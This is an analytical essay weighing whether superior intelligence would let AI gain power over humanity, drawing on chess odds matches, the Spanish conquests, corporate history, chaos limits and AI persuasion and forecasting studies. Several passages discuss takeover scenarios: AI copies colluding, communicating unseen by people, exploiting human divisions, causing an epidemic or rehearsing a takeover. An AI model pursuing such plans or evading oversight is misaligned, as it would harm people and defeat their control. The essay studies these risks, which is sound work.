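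Collard and colleagues suggest several reasons why hunter-gatherers might differ from farmers. For example, they may be better at sharing information within small groups, or population size may begin to matter only above roughly 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier study. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues give a simpler explanation in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. The model is about how many people share information, and a census of one group misses the people outside it whom its members learn from. Collard and colleagues had already rejected a similar objection, because they had also used ordinary population counts for farmers and still found the effect. But the objection could still hold, because a headcount might be a fair guide to who learns from whom among settled farmers and a bad one among hunter-gatherers who are in constant contact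 with their neighbours.

Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, volunteers made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The designs improved over the generations only when volunteers saw one person's work. Those who saw more planes had better designs available to copy, but may have had too much to keep in mind. In studies of real societies, cause and effect are also hard to separate, because better tools produce more food, which can support more people.

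The evidence on toolkits is therefore mixed, and the effect looks more reliable for farmers than for hunter-gatherers. The broader case for culture doesn't depend on that effect, because Bob would still have the aeroplane even if he and Alice had identical brains.

### What AI inherits

Defenders of the second-species argument can reply that AI starts with Bob's advantages, not in the Stone Age, because developers train it on an enormous share of what people have written down. But some knowledge isn't written down. Grace gives the example of a factory, which embodies the intellectual work of its builders even though its present owner may not be able to explain that work. People also pick up habits and customs by living among others. AI systems might acquire some of this too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

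Developers can also copy a trained model quickly and without loss, an advantage that no human society has had. An engineer takes about 20 years to raise and educate, and the engineer's children have to start from nothing. In Henrich's equation, copying without loss brings α close to zero, so skill could grow in a population of any size, and N could be as large as the supply of chips allowed. But β might be low, because identical copies may tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A million copies might then be less inventive than a million different people.

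The cultural explanation attributes human power to learning from others and coordinating in large numbers. AI might be unusually good at both, so the explanation is, if anything, a reason for concern about AI rather than reassurance.

But inheriting human culture gives an AI no lead over people, who have it too. Grace points out that someone twice as clever as everyone else would earn more and buy a bigger share of the technology everyone else was buying, but that technology wouldn't be twice as good. Grace expects AI systems to be in a similar position, with their work sold and the results added to the technology everyone shares. A household could develop its own private technology, but it does much better by going out to work. An AI may not even receive wages for its work, since its owner is likely to keep them.

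But on some problems, adding more people doesn't help. Grace imagines grading mathematical problems by difficulty, where the best mathematicians can solve problems at level 9 and nobody can solve one at level 10. Humanity as a whole then can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have overtaken all of humanity at that task. Something like this has now happened in mathematics. It would matter far more in a task that brings power directly, such as designing weapons, though the Manhattan Project needed a large workforce as well as a few geniuses.

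The comparison with chimpanzees has also led some people to think that a small step beyond human intelligence might vastly increase what AI can do, because human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains but human achievements are vastly greater. Grace replies that the small differences between the brains may include the ones that made communication possible, a step that AI could not take again. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* offers a related explanation: evolution had not directed chimpanzees' general intelligence towards learning economically valuable skills, but AI companies have strong reasons to direct their systems towards them from the start. If Grace or Ngo is right, AI has already had much of the benefit that separated people from chimpanzees, and its further progress may be less abrupt.

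### Clever people and powerful people

Comparing people with each other avoids the problem of comparing a species that has culture with one that doesn't. Everyone in a modern country can draw on much the same knowledge, so if intelligence is a great advantage in gaining power, clever people should have much more power than others.

Grace sees only a modest advantage. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent, but the two groups overlap heavily. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in world affairs. Grace also notes that many people who become rich and famous through their cognitive skills, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying those skills to an audience. Scientists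 and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich and famous less often. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, they should succeed in this way at least as often as the performers.

Grace's observations are rough, and fame and income are not the same as power. The comparison with comedians may also have more to do with show business, where a few people get nearly all the rewards. But even a fairly weak link between ability and influence can matter a good deal at the extremes, as simple arithmetic shows.

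Suppose the correlation between cognitive ability and influence is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Take someone who is 3 standard deviations above average in ability, which is true of about one person in 740. To get the best estimate of their influence, multiply the two numbers:

0.3 × 3 = 0.9

Their estimated influence is therefore 0.9 standard deviations above average. If both traits follow a bell curve, that puts them ahead of about 82% of people. This is a real advantage, but it is far less exceptional than their intelligence, which puts them in the top one in 740. About one in six people this clever would have less influence than the average person.

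The same correlation looks more impressive when applied to the chance of reaching the top. Someone 3 standard deviations above average in ability has about a 1.4% chance of being at least 3 standard deviations above average in influence, roughly ten times the 0.13% chance for a random member of the public. But the correlation also implies that someone 3 standard deviations above average in influence would, on average, be only 0.9 standard deviations above average in ability. A country's cleverest people could therefore have a much better chance than others of reaching the top, even if most of its leaders were not among the cleverest.

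Even that much influence may not be due to intelligence. Rich, well-connected parents can buy their children a good education and introduce them to useful people, which may raise both their test scores and their influence. But test scores are an imperfect measure of ability, so the true relationship between intelligence and influence could be stronger than the measured one.

It would be a mistake to extend this line to AI. For an AI 30 standard deviations above the average person, the formula would predict an influence score of 9, but that number would be meaningless because the correlation only describes the range in which people are found. Beyond that range, extra ability might stop helping, or it might begin to help much more. The correlation also comes from people, who all have bodies, mostly have legal rights, think at broadly similar speeds and can't copy themselves. An AI lacks some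 of these advantages and isn't bound by some of these limits.

The history of apes gives a good reason for caution here. If a scientist seven million years ago had measured how much the cleverest apes gained from being clever, they might have found that those apes ate slightly better and rose slightly higher in the group. Even if the measurements were perfectly accurate, the scientist could not have predicted cities or nuclear weapons from them.

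Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too similar for us to learn much from their differences. The gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By some guesses, the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is between 400 and 2,800 points. Human ability at chess therefore varies widely, and Grace thinks this is often true of other skills. This is a fair answer to the claim that people are nearly identical, but in chess both players start with the same pieces and skill decides nearly everything. Outside chess, the less skilled side may start with more resources.

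### Societies and conquests

Intelligence might benefit a society more than it benefits the individuals who have it. Someone who invents a vaccine keeps only a tiny part of the benefit, so a comparison of individuals' incomes would leave out nearly all of the vaccine's value. Clever people might also make those around them more productive or help build better institutions.

Some researchers have tried to test this by comparing countries' average IQ scores with their wealth. The two tend to rise together, but the data are disputed. For many poor countries, the averages come from small or unrepresentative samples, and tests developed in one culture may not measure the same thing in another. Wealth also pays for the schooling, food and health care that raise test scores, so it could influence scores at least as much as the reverse. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence in an argument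 about AI.

The idea is still plausible without them, since the cultural explanation of human power implies something similar. But it complicates the argument about catastrophe, because if most of the benefits of intelligence spread to everyone else, a highly intelligent AI working in a human economy would mainly make people more powerful. To gain most of the benefit themselves, AI systems would need to keep their discoveries private or form something like a society of their own.

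Encounters between separate societies are less reassuring. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with a force of 168.

There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. They had steel weapons, horses and ocean-going ships, none of which they had invented themselves, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done in Mexico. The conquests are therefore good evidence that accumulated culture brings power, but not that intelligence does so by itself. They also show that a small group with the right advantages can defeat a far larger one, which would matter if AI systems ever had technology that people lack.

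The Spaniards also benefited from local allies, disease and divisions among their opponents. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs supplied most of the army that took the capital, and smallpox had already killed a great many of the city's defenders, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his half-brother when Pizarro arrived. Without these advantages, forces of 500 and 168 men might well have achieved little.

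An AI could also look for allies and exploit the many divisions among humans. It couldn't count on an epidemic to help it, though it might be able to cause one. The more important difference is that the Aztecs and Incas had no time to catch up with Spanish technology. A soldier with a modern rifle could have held off many of Pizarro's men, but no single soldier can take over even a small town today, because other people have rifles too. Whether AI could repeat the conquests depends heavily on whether people have comparable AI on their side by then.

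AI Impacts takes some comfort from the fact that, after such conquests, powerful countries often controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. But often the colonists' descendants won independence, as in the United States and much of Latin America, and the original inhabitants did not get their land back. Colonial powers also frequently needed local people to work in their mines and on their plantations, while an AI with capable enough robots would not need human workers.

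### Companies

Grace objects to the case for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Large companies already know more and can do more than any individual, and they pursue goals that clearly differ from the good of humanity.

Nearly all of the argument that advanced AI would gain power also applies to corporations. Corporations are goal-directed because it benefits them, and their goals differ from people's. A company that cared only about revenue might serve its customers well for years, then use the influence it had gained to exploit them. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals. Corporations can also do things far beyond the ability of any one person, so the argument implies that they will accumulate power until they control the future, and that this future will contain almost nothing of value. Corporations do seek power and cause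 serious problems, but people and governments have mostly kept those problems under control.

Grace considers some possible reasons corporations haven't destroyed the world. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be intelligent or coherent enough. Any of these explanations might be correct, but then the argument about AI is incomplete until it includes that explanation as a premise and shows that AI is different in that respect.

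There are good reasons to think that AI could become more powerful than any company. Even the largest company employs fewer than one in a thousand of the world's people, and it can grow only by persuading more of them to join. Because its employees have their own goals, it spends much of its effort getting them to work together. It also can't come up with ideas that are beyond all of its employees, just as a thousand average chess players can't together play as well as a grandmaster. AI systems could be far more numerous than any company's staff, and individually more capable. Copies of the same model might also cooperate more easily than employees do, if they want the same things.

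The most important difference may be that a company can't do anything without people. If it plans something terrible, some of its employees may refuse to help, resign or call a journalist. A company run entirely by AI would lack this safeguard. But people would first have to let AI run the company, so this difference matters most in a world that has already given AI a great deal of control.

Having human employees is not a complete safeguard either. The East India Company began as a trading business and ended up ruling much of India, with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers. It needed many people's cooperation, which it got by paying them and exploiting rivalries between local rulers. The British state, a stronger organisation, ended its rule in 1858. Companies today are under control partly because governments are still stronger and because rival companies compete for their business.

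AI Impacts suggests that people could control AI systems in much the same way, by keeping track of which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for users. For this to work, people must be able to tell when a system is misbehaving, and the systems must not cooperate against them. Conspiracies are difficult for people. Coups, for example, often fail because the plotters can't be sure of one another, and anyone willing to betray the government might betray a fellow plotter. AI systems would face the same difficulty if they had different goals, or couldn't communicate without people noticing. Copies of a single model might have much less trouble, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do.

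## How much can better thinking achieve?

We can't tell from the records of animals, people and companies what a mind far better than any human's could do. That depends partly on headroom, the gap between human performance and the best possible performance.

Some things leave little or no room for improvement. Noughts and crosses is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. Grace points out that an AI might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so nobody will ever make one that is twice as good.

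There is probably more room for improvement where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone might have predicted that machines would be far better than people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads and arithmetic doesn't require that limit. Grace suspects that people often reuse mental abilities meant for something else. For example, Grace reports using what seem to be intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics.

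Competitive tasks can also leave a lot of room for improvement, because being slightly better than an opponent always helps. People had studied chess for centuries, yet *Just how good are modern chess computers* reports that by 2016 nobody had won a game against a top engine in almost a decade. That year's best engine, Stockfish 8, was rated about 3,378. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882, and with a gap that large the engine should take roughly 95% of the points. Another program, AlphaZero, then beat Stockfish 8.

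But if both sides in a contest improve, neither gains an advantage. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as they do now. Room for improvement in competitive tasks therefore gives AI power over people only if people don't have comparable AI working for them. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall, but doesn't think this is obvious.

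People may also be badly placed to judge how much better thinking can achieve. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky (2025) describes Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who believes he has reached the "top tier", where nobody can really be better than anyone else. A visiting International Master beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman attributes his loss to luck, because he can't see what was better about the master's moves. He later uses the same reasoning to argue that nothing could be much more intelligent than a person.

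This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people are close to the limits of intelligence. But it doesn't show how much room for improvement there is in politics or engineering, and few serious critics of the argument share Humman's view.

### The limits of prediction

Some things are impossible to predict far ahead, however intelligent the predictor. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) demonstrates this with a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces between three round discs, without friction or slope. The player wants to keep the ball between the discs as long as possible.

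Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between discs is at least 5 cm. Because the discs are curved, two balls on very slightly different paths bounce off at different angles and drift apart on the way to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 2L/R, which is 5. If k is this multiplier, then:

error after N bounces = starting error × k^N

Suppose the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, or 10^(−10) metres. After 12 bounces, the error is 5^12 times larger, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. No intelligence could predict much beyond 12 bounces, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

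Better instruments help surprisingly little. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only ln 10 / ln k bounces, which is about 1.4 when k is 5. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow predictions about three bounces ahead. Predicting 12 bounces ahead would take a camera a million times more precise.

Weather is the best-known real example. Detailed forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast much further ahead. An AI whose plan required a storm over a certain city on a certain day next month would be guessing. A plan that depended on the exact course of a riot or a stock market panic would probably have the same problem, though nobody has measured k for riots.

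Many other plans don't depend on chaotic systems. Engineers design bridges and computer chips so that small errors stay small. In other cases, only the average matters. A casino can predict its profit for the year without being able to predict the next spin of a roulette wheel. Someone who released a dangerous virus could be fairly sure that many people would catch it, even without knowing which people.

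An agent can also avoid the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that bring it straight back. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since even the best players avoid the unpredictable parts of the board. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that control usually means avoiding such situations.

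The commenter's argument is stronger on the question of power. A player who gets the ball back every few seconds never needs to predict 12 bounces. Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push now has a large effect later. NASA used this in the 1980s to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. The limit on prediction matters most for an agent that must act once and cannot correct its course afterward.

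Missing information can have a similar effect to chaos. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* suggests that in most important decisions a superintelligence might find an option with a 48% chance of success where a person would have found one with 45%. The value of that advantage depends on how many attempts the agent gets. An AI trading shares gets thousands, while an AI trying to overthrow a government may get only one. Over 1,000 separate decisions, the superintelligence would have more successes than the person about nine times out of ten. But a ten-step plan in which every step had to work would succeed about once in 1,500 attempts for the superintelligence and once in 2,900 for the person.

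### Waiting for experiments

A good plan may also need knowledge that nobody has yet, and experiments take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this to argue against the idea that a superintelligence could gain overwhelming technology within days or weeks. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, divides an agent's impact into three parts:

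impact = IKC + KC + C

- I is intelligence, which here means skill at picking out hypotheses that turn out to be right, given the same knowledge and computing power.
- K is the relevant knowledge that the agent can already use.
- C is control, or the actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow it to take.

Each is a score from 0 to 1. The term IKC covers new discoveries that the agent makes and puts to use, and KC covers things it does by following known methods. The last term, C, covers impact that requires neither brilliance nor expertise. For example, a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state can do enormous harm.

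The equation can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + IK). Doubling control always doubles the impact. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the impact by at most half, and reaches that limit only if the agent already has all the knowledge it needs. The equation therefore assumes that control matters more than intelligence, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Luuk presents it as an accounting device, not a calibrated law, and separately examines how quickly an intelligent agent could gain knowledge and control.

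For knowledge, Luuk imagines an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. With probability b, the agent picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random, and r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress. The chance that a given test pays off is then b + (1 − b)r, and a more intelligent agent makes progress faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of:

M = [b_high + (1 − b_high)r] / [b_low + (1 − b_low)r]

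If b is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, and one hypothesis in ten is good, M is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If half are good, M falls to 1.7, because guessing works nearly as well as thinking. As the share of good hypotheses approaches zero, M approaches its maximum of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Luuk then simulated agents exploring 100 real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. In the runs below, the agents started knowing 10% of them, and Luuk added nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In some runs, ten tests that unlocked many others also required approval, which made these ten take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time an agent took to make all the discoveries it could.

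| Setting | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

Intelligence speeds up discovery by about the same factor in both settings, but physical discovery remains slow. Even an agent that always chooses the best hypothesis needs 902 units, because it still has to run about nine tests at 100 units each. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover, because intelligence gives a large speed-up only when most ideas are bad, and finding the good ones in the physical world takes slow experiments. In an easier setting, where agents already knew 70% of the real hypotheses and Luuk added no useless ones, the speed-up was only 1.8 times.

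Luuk also finds that approvals hold back intelligent agents the most, which is true only in relative terms. Digital approvals slow the 0.9 agent almost fivefold and the 0.1 agent 1.6-fold, but they add less time to the 0.9 agent's total (41 units, against 56), and it still finishes well ahead.

The ceiling of 9 comes from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1, so it isn't a finding about AI. Luuk also tried an agent with a b of 0.0009, which raises the ceiling to 1,000. In the physical setting, the 0.9 agent was 82 times faster than this one. Nobody knows where human scientists fall on this scale, so we can't use the model to predict whether a superintelligence would make discoveries twice as fast as they do or a hundred times as fast.

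A more serious problem is that better thinking can't speed up a test in this model. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption, and accepts that better instruments could make later experiments much faster once someone had developed and checked them. If the perfect agent spent its first 100 units on an instrument that made every later test ten times faster, its nine tests would take 90 units, for a total of 190 instead of about 900.

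Clever design can also get more information from each test. Imagine that one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one by one would take about 500 tests on average. But if the compounds don't interfere with one another, a scientist could mix half of them, see whether the mixture works, and keep halving the group that contains the right one. That would take ten tests. Luuk's agents can't do this, because each of their tests covers a single hypothesis.

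Part of Luuk's argument holds despite these objections. If a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, running a hundred trials at once won't make it any shorter. The argument is strongest against scenarios in which an AI invents radically new physical technology within days. Luuk accepts that it is much weaker for software, where an AI can run tests at the speed of a computer, and that it doesn't help if existing knowledge is already enough to cause a catastrophe. It also gives little reassurance about an AI that is willing to wait a few years.

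### What understanding might unlock

In reply to Grace's essay, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist", meaning powers that are out of reach only because nobody understands enough to use them. A ribosome is a tiny machine, found in every living cell, that builds proteins according to instructions copied from the cell's genes. With such machines, grass can make more grass from little more than air, water, sunlight and soil. Physics evidently allows machines like this, so a mind that understood them well enough might be able to design its own.

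Soares is right that biology proves technology could do much more than it does now. Organisms can build copies of themselves from what they find in a field, which no human factory can do. But ribosomes don't show that thinking is the way to develop such technology, because evolution produced them without any understanding, through an immense amount of trial and error. If designing something comparable also took many slow tests, an AI's power would depend on experiments as well as cognition.

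In Yudkowsky's story, Humman says that a superintelligence would need "exactly as many experiments" as people do, with human hands to carry them out. Another character, Tessa, replies that people often invent things a decade later than they could have. Hot-air balloons are a more extreme case. The Montgolfier brothers flew one in 1783 using cloth, paper and fire, which people had had for centuries.

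Tessa also gives examples of AI replacing experiments. Researchers used to have to make a quantity of a protein and study it with X-rays to learn its shape, but the AI system AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape straight away. Researchers also used an AI model to design new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and some designs worked on the first try. As for human hands, she expects a superintelligence to build better robots than people can.

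These examples are enough to refute Humman, but they don't make experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures determined by experiment over about half a century. Only some of the bacteriophages worked, and the researchers had to make them to find out which. AI has been best at replacing experiments where people had already done many similar ones. No such store of results exists for machines unlike anything in biology, and an AI might have to build one first.

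Much therefore depends on how many powerful technologies are like the balloon, which only needed someone to think of it, and how many are like a new drug, which also needs experiments. The mathematical results of late 2026 suggest that people had overlooked a great deal in mathematics, but mathematics needs no experiments, so the results are a poor guide to fields that do.

### Skill against a head start

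An AI that could outthink people might still begin with far fewer resources than they have. Chess gives a rough measure of how well skill can make up for a lack of resources, because one side can start with pieces missing. Several people outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have trained versions of that free chess engine to play at such a disadvantage, or "at odds".

Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three matches in 2025 between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura lost two blitz matches, one in which Leela started without a knight and one in which it started without a rook. He did better in the rook match, but by less than he had expected. He drew the match in which Leela started without its queen, played at an even faster speed known as bullet.

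Other matches show how much extra time helps people. In November 2025, a group of strong players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2,166 played Leela at rook odds, with 90 minutes each and 30 extra seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that they won five of the 31 games and drew eight. Grandmasters from the world's top 50 did slightly worse in blitz, though they were rated more than 500 points higher.

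In another challenge, Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of its opponent's knights. Several grandmasters failed to win more games than they lost, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded with three minutes per player and one extra second per move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
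| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

The grandmaster Awonder Liang's results at knight odds show the effect of time within a single match. He drew four and lost six of ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won one of the other four games and drew three. Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, later won a match at knight odds in classical chess, the slowest form of the game, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close.

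The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from results like these that a slow game at rook odds would be an even contest for a player rated about 2,400, and one at knight odds for a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. Vastly superhuman skill is therefore worth roughly a knight against an expert with time to think. That is a lot in chess, where a grandmaster a knight down against an equal would normally resign. But no player could overcome a large enough handicap, since a lone king can't deliver checkmate.

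Leela wins by keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooks something. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine. Pinball players avoid chaos because the machine doesn't make mistakes, but in a contest between two minds, complications that make prediction harder can favour whichever one sees further ahead.

Chess leaves out much that would help a real AI, such as inventing new technology, copying itself and persuading people to change sides. It also leaves out things that would help people, who can't bring in more pieces or switch Leela off in the middle of a game. Both players can see the whole board, so neither has to run experiments or guess what the other has hidden.

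Practice is another difference. By December 2025, the versions of Leela that play at odds had completed more than a million games, and their developers had kept improving them. An AI couldn't rehearse a takeover a million times against real people, although it might be able to rehearse parts of one in simulation. People would have less practice too. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against Leela and came back to win the challenge, but people who lost control to an AI might not get a second attempt.

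## How much influence do AI systems gain in tests?

Researchers have also measured AI's influence more directly than with chess, by having AI systems argue with people, predict events, raise money and break into computer networks.

The results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but think few real-world tasks resemble it. They argue that chance plays such a large part in many other tasks, including these two, that people already perform about as well as possible.

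### Persuasion

Early studies of AI persuasion had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, did as well as human writers or better, and others in which they did worse. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that AI could be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, but those people were ordinary crowd workers.

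In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against much stronger opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

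The table shows how far each type of persuader moved opinion, relative to the comparison group.

| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
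| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours, with coaching on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders.

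Coaching helped the debaters very little. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but were only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could have been due to chance.

Slowing the AI down made much more difference. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

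Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is only a correlation, and the slowed AI also kept people waiting, which could have made it less persuasive for other reasons. But participants rated the slowed AI much lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and only somewhat lower for how enjoyable it was or how well it understood them.

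If claims are what matter, each additional one adds less, because the relationship is logarithmic and each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points. Another 4.2 points would take roughly 114 claims in total, or about eight a minute in a 14-minute conversation. Few people could follow that, so an AI would probably need some other method to become much more persuasive.

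Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate ones were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up.

### Scale, training and prompting

An earlier study compared AI systems with one another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. More computing power in a model's initial training made it more persuasive, on average by:

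gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

C₁ is the computing power used to train one model, and C₂ is the computing power used to train a larger one. Using ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points, and using a hundred times as much adds about 3.2.

Later training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. By the formula, a developer relying on size alone would need about 160 times the computing power to gain that much. Among models that companies had trained heavily with their own methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

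They also tried training models specifically to persuade. The most successful method generated at least a dozen draft replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the listener's mind most. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

Prompting helped too. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction to persuade. Giving the AI personal information about the listener, a common worry, added less than half a point on average.

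Many of these gains came with a drop in accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, since telling a different model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

More capable models therefore tend to persuade better, but capability is not the only factor. In the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive in a group that included much older models. Yet a small model with the right training could match a far larger one, so someone who wanted a persuasive AI would not need the most intelligent one.

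The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their single conversation. The AI's effect was still larger than the human persuaders', but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

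### Forecasting

Anyone planning to gain power would benefit from knowing what will happen next. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It is based on the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

- p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event.
- o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compares AI models with superforecasters, using a score where lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.09 on that question, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in about 15 months. The institute projected that AI would catch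 up in late 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, scored slightly behind them. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least that far behind about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%, which is weaker support for a tie.

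Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison were no longer being updated. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but it agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually match the human score by luck.

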